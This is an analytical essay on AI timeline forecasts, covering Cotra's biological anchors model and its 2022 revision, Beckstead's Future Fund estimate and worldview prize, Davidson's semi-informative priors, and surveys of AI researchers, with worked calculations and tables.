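| Networks' efficiency compared with the brain's | Judged, with comparisons between technologies and their natural counterparts |
| Data needed per parameter | Measured on existing networks, then extrapolated to far larger ones |
| Horizon length and anchor weights | Judged |
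| Yearly fall in the requirement | Measured on image recognition, then slowed down by judgement |
| Ceiling on that fall | Judged |
| Price of computation | Measured up to 2020, judged afterwards |
| Spending on the largest run | Judged, from what companies might be willing to pay |

### How far one input moves the date

A simplified version of the model, with only the medium-horizon anchor at its median, illustrates how the parts interact. The requirement in 2020 is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2025, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, using the hardware price from Cotra's 2022 update. After that, affordable computation doubles 0.9 times a year (0.5 from spending and 0.4 from price). If the requirement halves every *h* years without a ceiling, the two meet *t* years after 2020, where

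$$\frac{t}{h}+0.9\,(t-5)=\log_2\frac{3\times10^{34}}{3.8\times10^{27}}\approx 22.9$$

| Halving time of the requirement | Years after 2020, no ceiling | Years after 2020, saving stops at a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 2 years (Cotra's choice) | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 16 months | 16.6 | 19.4 |
| 7.6 months (a threefold saving each year) | 11.0 | 19.4 |

Cutting the halving time from two years to 7.6 months moves the date from 2039 to the start of 2031 if algorithmic savings have no ceiling. With Cotra's ceiling, it moves the date by only about ten weeks, because the savings reach their thousandfold limit in 2026 and developers must then wait for cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Someone who suspected in 2020 that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed could have corrected the rate, seen the date hardly move, and wrongly concluded that the rate didn't matter.

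### The revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, partly for hardware reasons that Hadshar describes. The 2020 forecast was based on an older chip, and the newer one was two to three times as powerful. The forecast also used rental prices, while large companies paid a third to a half as much. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical capacity, up from a third. Together, these corrections mean that a dollar buys 6 to 13 times as much computation. In the simplified model, that makes the date only two or three years earlier, so most of the ten-year change must have had other causes. Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which would push the date later.

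Cotra wrote that the changes came largely from thinking more and talking with people "rather than updates from events in the world". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, counted about five changes to the model that shortened her timelines, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

### What the data showed

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that most of its premises had held. AI had improved mainly because developers used more computation. Better algorithms had multiplied the effect of that computation, as the model assumed. Spending and chip prices had also come close to the forecast. The spending forecast was especially impressive because the largest training run Cotra used as a benchmark in 2020 had cost about $1 million, and she predicted a $1 billion run within five years.

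Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model added AI's contribution to its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation (the amount of computation times algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, while the expected gain was about 30%. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap in effective computation. Most of the rest came from longer training runs, which the models left out, and from small errors in the same direction. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030.

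Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that between 2012 and 2019 the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a goal that nobody has reached. She warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Later research found that the rate differs about tenfold between easy tasks, where the simple improvements are used up, and hard ones.

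Alexander gives the model credit because, once corrected, it produces a date that "matches the current vibes". This test is weaker than it sounds. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the date can only be compared with what informed people now believe, and some of them formed their beliefs using this model. A commenter under the review says the report moved their estimate from about 2050 to about 2030 once they had put in their own values, and that it also influenced Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay predicting rapid progress. The growth rates are better evidence because they were measured independently of anyone's opinion. They show that the forecast's path was wrong, even though its final date can't yet be checked. An arrival around 2030 wouldn't strictly refute the forecast, since its probability of that was about one in ten.

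### Corrections from readers

The most useful comment came from David Schneider-Joseph, and Alexander repeated part of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how much worse the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain, and her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provide little information about the algorithms of 2020. His objection applies whether the gap is the roughly 2.5 orders of magnitude he quotes or the single order of magnitude that Cotra's final network size allows for. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared networks with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, which would make the estimate specific to 2020. Cotra does write in her report that the framework implied networks somewhat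 more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and that this didn't seem obviously wrong.

Schneider-Joseph also went back to Hernandez and Brown's paper. Besides the 16-month figure, it contains halving times from 25 days to six months, mainly for harder tasks and for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. With a halving time of six months and no ceiling, the simplified model gives 2029. The evidence for much faster progress was therefore already in Cotra's main source, though it covered short periods and few tasks. (Another reader noted that Alexander had called AlexNet a task. It is a network, and the task was ImageNet, a collection of images to classify.)

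Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had attacked the report in a December 2021 essay, objected to Alexander's claim that no fundamental change of method had occurred. His essay had warned that developers would find algorithms that "eat" computing power in a different way. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he said this included letting a model compute for longer before it answers and rewarding chains of reasoning that end well, both of which became important around 2024. He said he hadn't named either technique in the essay because he didn't want to draw attention to them. The essay does contain the general warning, but readers have only his word that he predicted these techniques. He also argued, independently of that prediction, that even an advance within existing methods would make the forecast wrong if it saved more computation than a halving every two years.

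A critic replying to Alexander on LessWrong was harsher about the method. The critic argued that rough estimates work when each factor is off by perhaps two times, because the errors partly cancel. With five such factors, the product is typically less than fivefold off. But if the estimator doesn't understand one of the factors at all, the error has no limit. The critic took the nematodes as a sign that this had happened, since the computation done by individual worms has little to do with how humans evolved. Alexander had said that the extreme anchors cancel out and that keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. The critic compared this to an economist who includes both the Second Coming and an alien landing in next year's forecast and says that the two balance.

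The comparison is fair as a criticism of how Cotra chose the anchors, but it doesn't explain why the date was late. The medium-horizon anchor doesn't involve worms, and it still gives 2039 with her other inputs. The evolution anchor may also be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions its use as an upper bound, because it counts the animals' brains but perhaps not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in. Estimates of that computation range from negligible to 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

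### Whether the conclusion came first

The most serious criticism came from Ngo, who suggested that social pressure, rather than the model, had more or less determined Cotra's date. He suggested that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. He was describing the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not accusing her of deception. As evidence, he pointed to her 2022 revision, which moved the date in the same direction as opinion around her, even though she said events had played little part. He also noted, as evidence against his view, that she made the revision before ChatGPT came out and opinion shifted most.

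Yudkowsky's objection is older and broader. In Alexander's paraphrase of the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biologically inspired estimate showing that AGI is thirty years away. Cotra's estimate of 2050 was exactly thirty years away when she made it. Moravec's is an exception, since according to Alexander he predicted 2010 in 1990, only twenty years ahead. In the same paraphrase, Open Philanthropy's side answers that the method would also have given a date around 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years. That would be a good defence, because a method that always put AGI thirty years away would have given earlier dates in those years. But Schneider-Joseph's objection weakens it. If the comparison with kidneys and leaves gives the same starting point in 2000 as in 2020, the earlier forecast includes twenty more years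 of algorithmic progress by any given date, so it should predict an earlier arrival unless something else compensates.

In an exchange in 2025 and 2026 about what Open Philanthropy used to believe, Yudkowsky blamed the organisation more than Cotra. He prefers to blame those who select or reward people for having an opinion, rather than the people themselves. A comment under the LessWrong reply describes how such selection could happen without dishonesty. An institution commissions a 169-page report and somehow ends up giving the job to someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that the institution doesn't find shocking.

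Alexander had taken the charge seriously in 2022 but believed it less after looking into the details. He argued that Cotra had little freedom over the input that went wrong, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed, and that even rounding its figure in the other direction would have left the date far too late. His first argument is overstated. Cotra cited a second study, by Katja Grace, which she chose not to examine in detail, and the study she used contained the faster rates that Schneider-Joseph found. Ngo replied that there had been room for adjustment, since the 2022 changes prove that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date.

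The report's drafts would be the most helpful evidence for telling an honest mistake from a conclusion fixed in advance. If the date was chosen first, a change that moved the forecast earlier should soon be followed by another that moved it later. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reviews a draft from April 2020, three months before the date on the released version. The direction of Cotra's judgement calls is less informative than it seems. She made her forecast later by assuming slower algorithmic progress than had been measured, and earlier by forecasting a billion-dollar training run. Someone aiming for 2050 and someone with no target might well both make one choice in each direction.

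It would also help to see how Cotra responded to a better estimate of one of her inputs, since a forecaster who trusts her model should enter the new figure and accept the resulting date. Her revision doesn't show whether she would, because Epoch AI published its estimate of a nine-month halving time four months later, in December 2022. Testing Yudkowsky's version would require looking at the other reports Open Philanthropy commissioned. Ngo thinks several had similar problems, including one in which Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at only 5%. If the reports all erred towards what respectable people already believed, that would count against Open Philanthropy, though colleagues who share evidence can also make the same mistakes honestly.

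The spreadsheet can produce very different dates depending on the assumptions entered. Kokotajlo used it to get a median of about 2030. Hadshar got about 2090 by entering forecasts from a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters. Those forecasts were for the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and for spending to double only every 8.4 years. Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why people don't admit that they start with an intuition and then choose parameters to fit it, if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people generally tend to fit models to what they already believe.

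Defenders of the report say critics forget what people believed in 2020. Many effective altruists then had longer timelines than Cotra's, and she argued in the report against putting much probability on dates after 2100. She also noted that advisers she respected expected AI sooner, and she shortened her estimate within two years. Karnofsky said in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky mostly criticized assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the report explicitly doesn't make.

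A mistaken input is enough to explain why the date was late, so we don't need to suppose that anyone adjusted a parameter to fit social expectations. But those expectations could still have mattered, because people rarely recheck an input when the answer looks sensible. One reader who admired the report said that if Cotra had been right about algorithmic progress, "I wouldn't have believed it", and they would have discounted the whole report. Readers like that ask an author far more questions about a surprising date than about 2050.

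### What the model was worth to those who borrowed it

Karnofsky called the method the biggest input into his timelines apart from trust in other people, and the funder Nick Beckstead also drew on it. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. The report has held up well as an argument that transformative AI was likely this century, which was enough to change the plans of a reader who had assumed it was centuries away. But it was misleading for choices that depend on whether AI arrives in ten years or thirty.

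The model's great advantage over a bare median is that readers can find its mistakes. When Epoch's data contradicted one of its numbers, Crox replaced that number, and the effect on the date was clear. Readers can check the superforecasters' inputs in the same way. By 2023, the most expensive training run had already passed the $35 million they expected for 2024. If someone says "2050" without giving reasons, later data can suggest that they were wrong but not why, and nobody else can correct the estimate.

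Anyone who reuses the model also repeats its errors. Davidson added a new mechanism but kept the old rate of algorithmic progress, so his 2043 and Cotra's 2053 were too late for largely the same reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single values where it needed distributions, particularly for chip prices and algorithmic progress, which made its results too confident. With distributions, a formal test might have shown how much the results depended on those inputs. Even without such a test, Cotra had told readers which input she had studied least, and checking it would probably have taught a funder more in 2020 than collecting more medians.

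## A funder's blended estimate and the prizes offered for changing it

Cotra built a model and took her date from it. Funders more often read several reports and settle on a number that fits their overall impression. Nick Beckstead published an estimate of this kind on 23 September 2022, while he was head of the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He put a 20% chance on AGI by 1 January 2043 and a 60% chance by 1 January 2100. He explained how he had reached these numbers and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change his mind enough.

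He defines AGI by imagining a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI has arrived once AI systems transform the world as profoundly as such programs would, even if people still do a few jobs, such as giving emotional support. If AI wipes out humanity first, that also counts as AGI arriving. The percentages are odds at which he would have been roughly indifferent between betting for and against. He presented them as his own rather than the Future Fund's.

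### How Beckstead reached 20%

Beckstead said he was blending several intuitive models. These were the main considerations behind them:

- Computers will eventually be able to do what brains do. Here he pointed to Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computation.
- A prior, meaning a probability chosen before looking at the detailed evidence, already gives AGI a real chance within twenty years. He liked the version by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which gave 8% by 2036.
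- Hardware and algorithms will probably keep improving for some decades but perhaps not for many, so the early decades get more probability than the later ones.
- AGI might need anything from the brain's own computation up to a few orders of magnitude less than evolution's, with each tenfold step equally likely. He noted that Cotra's report had a similar bottom line.
- Deep learning had progressed so far that he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years. But no argument for such early dates had impressed him enough to move him far from the other considerations.

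He summarized the result as a roughly trapezoidal curve, with the probability per year about twice as high at the start as in 2100. The remaining 40% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never comes. It allows for a shortage of data or hardware, technological stagnation, and difficulties he hadn't thought of.

The shape and the two published percentages can be checked against each other. Let *x* be the share of the time from September 2022 to 2100 that has passed. If the yearly probability falls in a straight line to half its starting value, and the total by 2100 is 60%, then

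$$P(\text{AGI by } x)=0.8x-0.2x^2$$

At the start of 2043, *x* is 0.262 and the formula gives 19.6%, so the figures are consistent. The curve also implies figures that Beckstead didn't publish: about 14% by the end of 2036, about 35% by the end of 2060, and a median in the early 2080s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 a month earlier. Beckstead knew this and mentioned that her timelines were now shorter. His median was still some forty years later than hers, although he called her report much deeper than his own thinking on the hardware question.

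"I stand by the distribution more than the microfoundation," Beckstead wrote, meaning that he trusted the distribution more than any explanation of what produces it. That makes his estimate harder to correct than Cotra's, because a reader who learns that algorithms are improving faster than expected can't tell how much to change his distribution.

The inputs also overlap. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote all three reports and the Karnofsky essay that Beckstead recommended for bringing them together. Beckstead acknowledged that he was citing the organisation heavily, partly because he knew its work well. He had also prompted Davidson's investigation, according to Davidson's acknowledgements. Cotra's model starts from Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and Karnofsky draws on Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson, so any rough agreement among the four comes partly from their reliance on Carlsmith's number.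 The main input from elsewhere was Beckstead's impression of deep learning, which he didn't try to quantify.

### Karnofsky's synthesis and its missing weights

In *AI Timelines* (September 2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He meant AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", which is vaguer than Beckstead's definition but probably describes much the same event. A one-page table summarises the research he relied on. Some of it gives dates, and some only assesses how surprising an early date would be, for instance by examining whether economic history rules out growth above 30% a year.

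| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, as Karnofsky read it | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's 2020 report | 18% | over 50% | about 80% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Beckstead, with the first two figures implied by his curve | 14% | 35% | 60% |

In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco found that Karnofsky hadn't stated how much weight he gave each source in getting from the first three rows to the fourth. They counted six Open Philanthropy analyses among the nine pieces in his table, something he had already pointed out in general terms. Only three of the nine gave probabilities for particular years.

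Simon and Vasco tried to reconstruct the step by fitting curves to those three forecasts and combining them in several ways. In some versions they weighted each source by the inverse of its variance, which gave 65% to Cotra, 30% to the survey and 5% to Davidson. This weighting is questionable because it favors narrow forecasts, and a forecast may be narrow only because its author was overconfident. Across the versions, the probability ranged from 8% to 25% by 2036, from 11% to 42% by 2060, and from 18% to 80% by 2100. They concluded that Karnofsky's figures were reasonable, even though his 50% for 2060 lies above their range. They attributed the discrepancy partly to having fitted their curves only to the figures for 2036 and 2100.

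Beckstead's figures fall inside all three ranges. A median of 2060 and a median in the 2080s therefore both pass the test, so it hardly restricts what a reader of these reports may believe. Since Karnofsky and Beckstead read largely the same ones, most of the gap between their estimates must come from how they weighed the reports (and perhaps from their definitions).

### Davidson's prior

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI at a conference at Dartmouth College. Once a year this person hears how much work and computation have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what chance they should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

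Laplace's rule of succession gives a first answer. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. If each year of AI research is a trial, then after 64 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is 20%. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, and ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast.

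Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but lowers the chance for the first year from 1/2 to 1/*N*. In the version he favours, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). To find the chance that the next *m* years all fail, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N+n+i}\right)=\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

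The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 16/379, or about 4%.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance by 2036, after 64 years of failure |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central choice) | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on *N*. Davidson chose it by looking at four groups of comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He called all the arguments from these cases fairly weak. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 for the first-year chance, and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

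If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, the odds of success within 299 years of starting are even. Sixty-four years of failure then reduce the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that people who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% can't base that mainly on past failures. They must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

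The central estimate of 8% comes from changing what counts as a trial. Researchers' total working time and the computation used for the largest AI systems were both growing quickly. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in one of these, many more trials will take place by 2036 than if each trial is a calendar year. With the central first-year chance, counting calendar years gives 4%, counting researchers' time gives 8%, and counting computation gives 15%. Davidson initially gave each method a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, which produces a weighted sum of 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), or 8.1%. He also gave some weight to counting only from 2000, when computation on the scale of the brain became affordable, and reduced the weight of versions in which AGI by 2020 had been more likely. After these adjustments the result was still about 8%, with a range from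 1% to 18% for other inputs he found plausible.

Such a prior changes with the size of a training run but not with anything the trained system does, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Evidence about how close AGI is, which many people consider the most important kind, has to come from somewhere else. The prior also can't represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive in a particular period, such as between 2050 and 2070. One reader pointed out that it would work equally well for mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality, and Davidson agreed that the framework applies to other technologies. The forecast falls as time passes without AGI. In the comments under Open Philanthropy's forum post about the report, Davidson wrote that his 8% for 2036 would drop to about 4% if there were still no AGI by the end of 2028.

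In the same comments, he said he might have chosen low first-year chances partly because he knew that AGI hadn't arrived. The formula also lowers the estimate because AGI hasn't arrived, so it would count that evidence twice and give too low a result.

The academics who reviewed the report had other worries, some of which a commenter collected under Beckstead's announcement. The economist Robin Hanson was concerned about the shape of the curve. If AGI is most likely in some later period, a curve that starts high and falls will be most wrong about the earliest dates, which the report was written to estimate. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern wasn't comfortable using any single probability distribution for this question. The commenter called the reviews strongly negative. Davidson replied that they mostly criticised the precision of his number without arguing that it was too high or too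 low, and that Halpern had called the report the most serious attempt of its kind he had seen. Both descriptions are fair, but criticism of the number's precision doesn't help a funder decide whether 8% should be 2% or 20%.

Beckstead used the prior mostly as a lower bound. It gives 20% by 2100, compared with his own 60%. The other 40 percentage points came from his expectations about hardware, algorithms and deep learning.

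### What the Future Fund would pay for

Beckstead offered prizes for changing three probability estimates. The third was the chance that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it can't control AGI.

| Proposition | Beckstead's figure | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
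| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The fund also offered smaller prizes for work that didn't move a number that far, including $200,000 for an analysis good enough to become the standard reference or critique. The fund would judge the entries itself, but entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, was to choose a panel of superforecasters as a check. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the large prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. Beckstead noted that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions, and compared them to a jury of smart, impartial laypeople.

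He justified the sums by saying that better estimates could change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". A $1.5 million prize would pay for itself if it made $200 million of that spending 0.75% more useful.

Several readers asked why only large changes should win, when the fund could pay in proportion to how much each essay changed its estimate. Beckstead answered that large changes have clearer consequences and are easier to recognise. One commenter added that a change ten times as large can be worth about a hundred times as much. Suppose a funder divides her budget between work that helps if AGI comes early and work that helps if it comes late, with logarithmically diminishing returns, and starts at 50% for each. If she moves to 51% for early AGI, she shifts 1% of her budget, and the shifted money does only about 1% more good than before. If she moves to 60%,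 she shifts ten times as much money and gains about ten times as much on each dollar.

Another commenter pointed out problems with paying by threshold. Two essays might each move the fund's estimate halfway to 45%, leaving it unclear who should be paid. An entrant who has found evidence on both sides also has an incentive to submit only the evidence for one side. A different reader suggested rewarding work that made the estimate more resilient without changing it, since a funder who expects to change her mind less can commit more money now. Beckstead thought this was reasonable but hard to communicate. He expected that reading the best arguments for very different views would do the most to make his own views more robust.

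The most common complaint was that entrants didn't know what Beckstead's view depended on. Some believed that existing work should already have pushed him past 45%. Cotra's new median of 2040 implied more than a 50% chance by 2043, and Metaculus had also shown a median of 2040 for its own definition of AGI that May. Beckstead had presumably read most of the work entrants would cite. It was hard for them to write an essay without knowing why that work hadn't persuaded him.

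### How far a 20% belief can be expected to move

Probability theory limits how much Beckstead himself could have expected to be persuaded. If someone's beliefs are well formed, the average of the probabilities she might assign later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals the probability she assigns now. If the average were higher, she would already have a reason to raise her current estimate. Pruss (2023) expresses this by saying that a Bayesian's credences are a martingale.

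Let *q* be the chance that a person now at 20% will ever reach 45%. Suppose she stops the clock at the first moment she gets there. Her belief is then at least 45%, and in all other cases it ends no lower than zero. So

$$0.20\;\ge\;0.45\,q+0\,(1-q),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q\le\frac{0.20}{0.45}\approx 44\%$$

By the same reasoning, her chance of ever reaching 75% is at most 27%. Carlsmith's general rule is that people should never be more than 50% confident that their credence will later double, or more than 10% confident that it will grow tenfold.

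Her chance of reaching 45% is as high as 44% only if her belief falls to zero in every case where it doesn't reach 45%. If her belief moves in small steps, it must pass 10% before it reaches zero, and the chance of reaching 45% before 10% is (20 − 10)/(45 − 10), or 29%. Her chance of ever reaching 45% is also at least 20%, because she thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, and if it does, she will pass 45% on the way to certainty. The chance is therefore between 20% and 44%, although most of it may belong to the years after a three-month contest.

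A well-formed belief can still change within this limit. Beckstead wrote that he and his colleagues strongly suspected that the fund was badly wrong about AI in some way. They could suspect this and still estimate 20%, as long as the possible changes balance. A person could be certain that next month's evidence will move her to either 10% or 45%, and still be right to say 20% today, if the chances are 5/7 and 2/7. Her estimate would have almost no resilience, and research would be worth a lot to her.

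She can even know which way her belief will probably move. Davidson's forecast for 2036 is likely to fall from 8% to 4% by the end of 2028, because AGI probably won't arrive before then. The average is still 8%, because there is about a 4% chance that AGI does arrive and the forecast jumps to 100%. Pruss retells a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek in which a change is certain. A cable technician will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., with equal chances for morning and afternoon. There is sure to be a moment just after 8 when he hasn't come yet and "afternoon" is slightly more likely than before, so one can be certain of a tiny rise in advance, though not of a large one.

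The rule catches only fairly large mistakes. If Beckstead had thought there was a 50% chance that his estimate would one day reach 45%, he could have satisfied the rule by raising it from 20% to 22.5%. If he had thought the chance was 90%, he would have needed an estimate of at least 40.5%. The rule also applies only to a person's expectations about their own beliefs. The commenters who were sure that good arguments would take him past 45% weren't breaking it, because they started from higher probabilities than he did.

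### Emrik's objection

In a forum post on 5 November, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, Emrik (2022) questioned whether anyone should be working on such essays, arguing that the prize would draw people away from looking for ways to make AI safe. A perfect forecast of AGI wouldn't by itself make AGI safer. Researchers in a young field tend to do best when they follow their own judgement about what is most useful, and a very large reward for one narrow kind of work interferes with that judgement. Emrik also expected forecasting to reach diminishing returns sooner than research on solutions, and thought that research on solutions teaches people more about timelines than forecasting teaches them about solutions.

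One commenter replied that information was unusually valuable to the Future Fund. If an entrant convinced the fund that catastrophe was very likely, it might put almost all its money into AI safety, which would pay for a lot of the work Emrik cared about. Another commenter valued forecasting as a way to improve one's picture of the world, and said that estimates of nuclear risk had affected some people's decisions. This commenter guessed that Emrik was assuming AI safety was the top priority, in which case checking would indeed have little value.

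A day later Emrik thought the arguments less important than before, and restated them as a conditional. If a person's estimates already favour direct work, and no likely evidence would change that, then more forecasting is wasteful for that person. The Future Fund might not be in that position. The restated objection is hard to dispute, because it follows from the definition of the value of information. The original worry about the people writing the essays could still apply, since a researcher who is sure she should work on safety may be wasting three months on an essay that is valuable to the fund. The prize money was meant to compensate her, but it doesn't replace the safety research she would have done in that time.

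### What became of the contests

The contest ended before its 23 December deadline, when FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing only for himself, added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Some people had already published their entries. EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) lists more than a dozen, with arguments ranging from "AGI isn't close" to "strong general AI is coming soon".

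Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy promised a new contest in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022). Work published since the launch of the old contest would be eligible. Open Philanthropy opened the new contest in March 2023 with *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), offering six winners a total of $225,000, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize.

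The new rules avoided some of the old problems because an essay could win without pushing a number past a threshold. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), it could win by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution or by clarifying what further research would be worth doing. Changes in judges' beliefs counted for 67% of the score and clearer concepts for 33%. The judges were anonymous employees whose own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%. These happen to be the two figures at which the Future Fund would have paid out $500,000. Although these colleagues had read much of the same material, their estimates differed by as much as Beckstead had thought would transform his grantmaking.

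Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. The two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within thirty years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its good behaviour. Of the six winning essays, only the one about markets was mainly about when transformative AI would arrive. The others were about risk, and most argued for a lower estimate of it.

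Schukraft didn't report whether any judge's probability had moved. Given how the scoring worked, the winning essays probably changed somebody's mind about something, but outsiders can't tell by how much or in which direction. Schukraft wrote that the judges disagreed with some of the winning conclusions and rewarded clear argument, and that a different panel might reasonably have picked different winners. The contest may have been useful to the judges, but it gave everyone else only essays and no new estimate to use.

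Another Future Fund project survived the bankruptcy. In 2022 the fund had started a review by superforecasters of Carlsmith's report estimating the risk from power-seeking AI. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the project through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, which also covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Carlsmith, whose views the review was meant to test, reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, close to the 41% or 42% that Beckstead's trapezoid implies for that date. They also gave an 80% chance of a differently defined kind of advanced AI by the same year, and Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions could justify so large a gap.

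The superforecasters' overall probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%, compared with 5% in Carlsmith's original report. Carlsmith said he had updated somewhat towards their view, but not heavily. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, he didn't know how much to trust their track record on questions about the distant future, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He still accepted that he should update somewhat, because if their agreement would have made him more confident, their disagreement should make him less confident.

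## Estimates from surveys of AI researchers and AI safety leaders

Carlsmith moved his estimate slightly towards the superforecasters' because he thought their disagreement deserved some weight. By the same reasoning, asking as many informed people as possible should help. In two surveys, very different groups answered similar questions. AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task, while AI safety leaders surveyed in early 2026 gave a median of 2033 for machines that can do most jobs. A newcomer could take either date as the view of experts in general.

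### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led this survey four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, her team looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and received 2,778 responses (15%). The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore whether anyone would use the machines, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

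*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves year by year. In the 2023 survey, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the summer 2022 survey, so it moved one year earlier in six years, and then 13 years earlier in the 14 months during which ChatGPT came out. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences, but this hardly affects the comparison, because authors from those two gave almost the same dates in 2023 as everyone else.

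Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved one year earlier on average. Distant dates have more room to move than near ones, but the long-range answers may also partly reflect the general mood.

The 2047 figure is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and its October 2025 *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". As of May 2026, it hadn't posted them on its blog.

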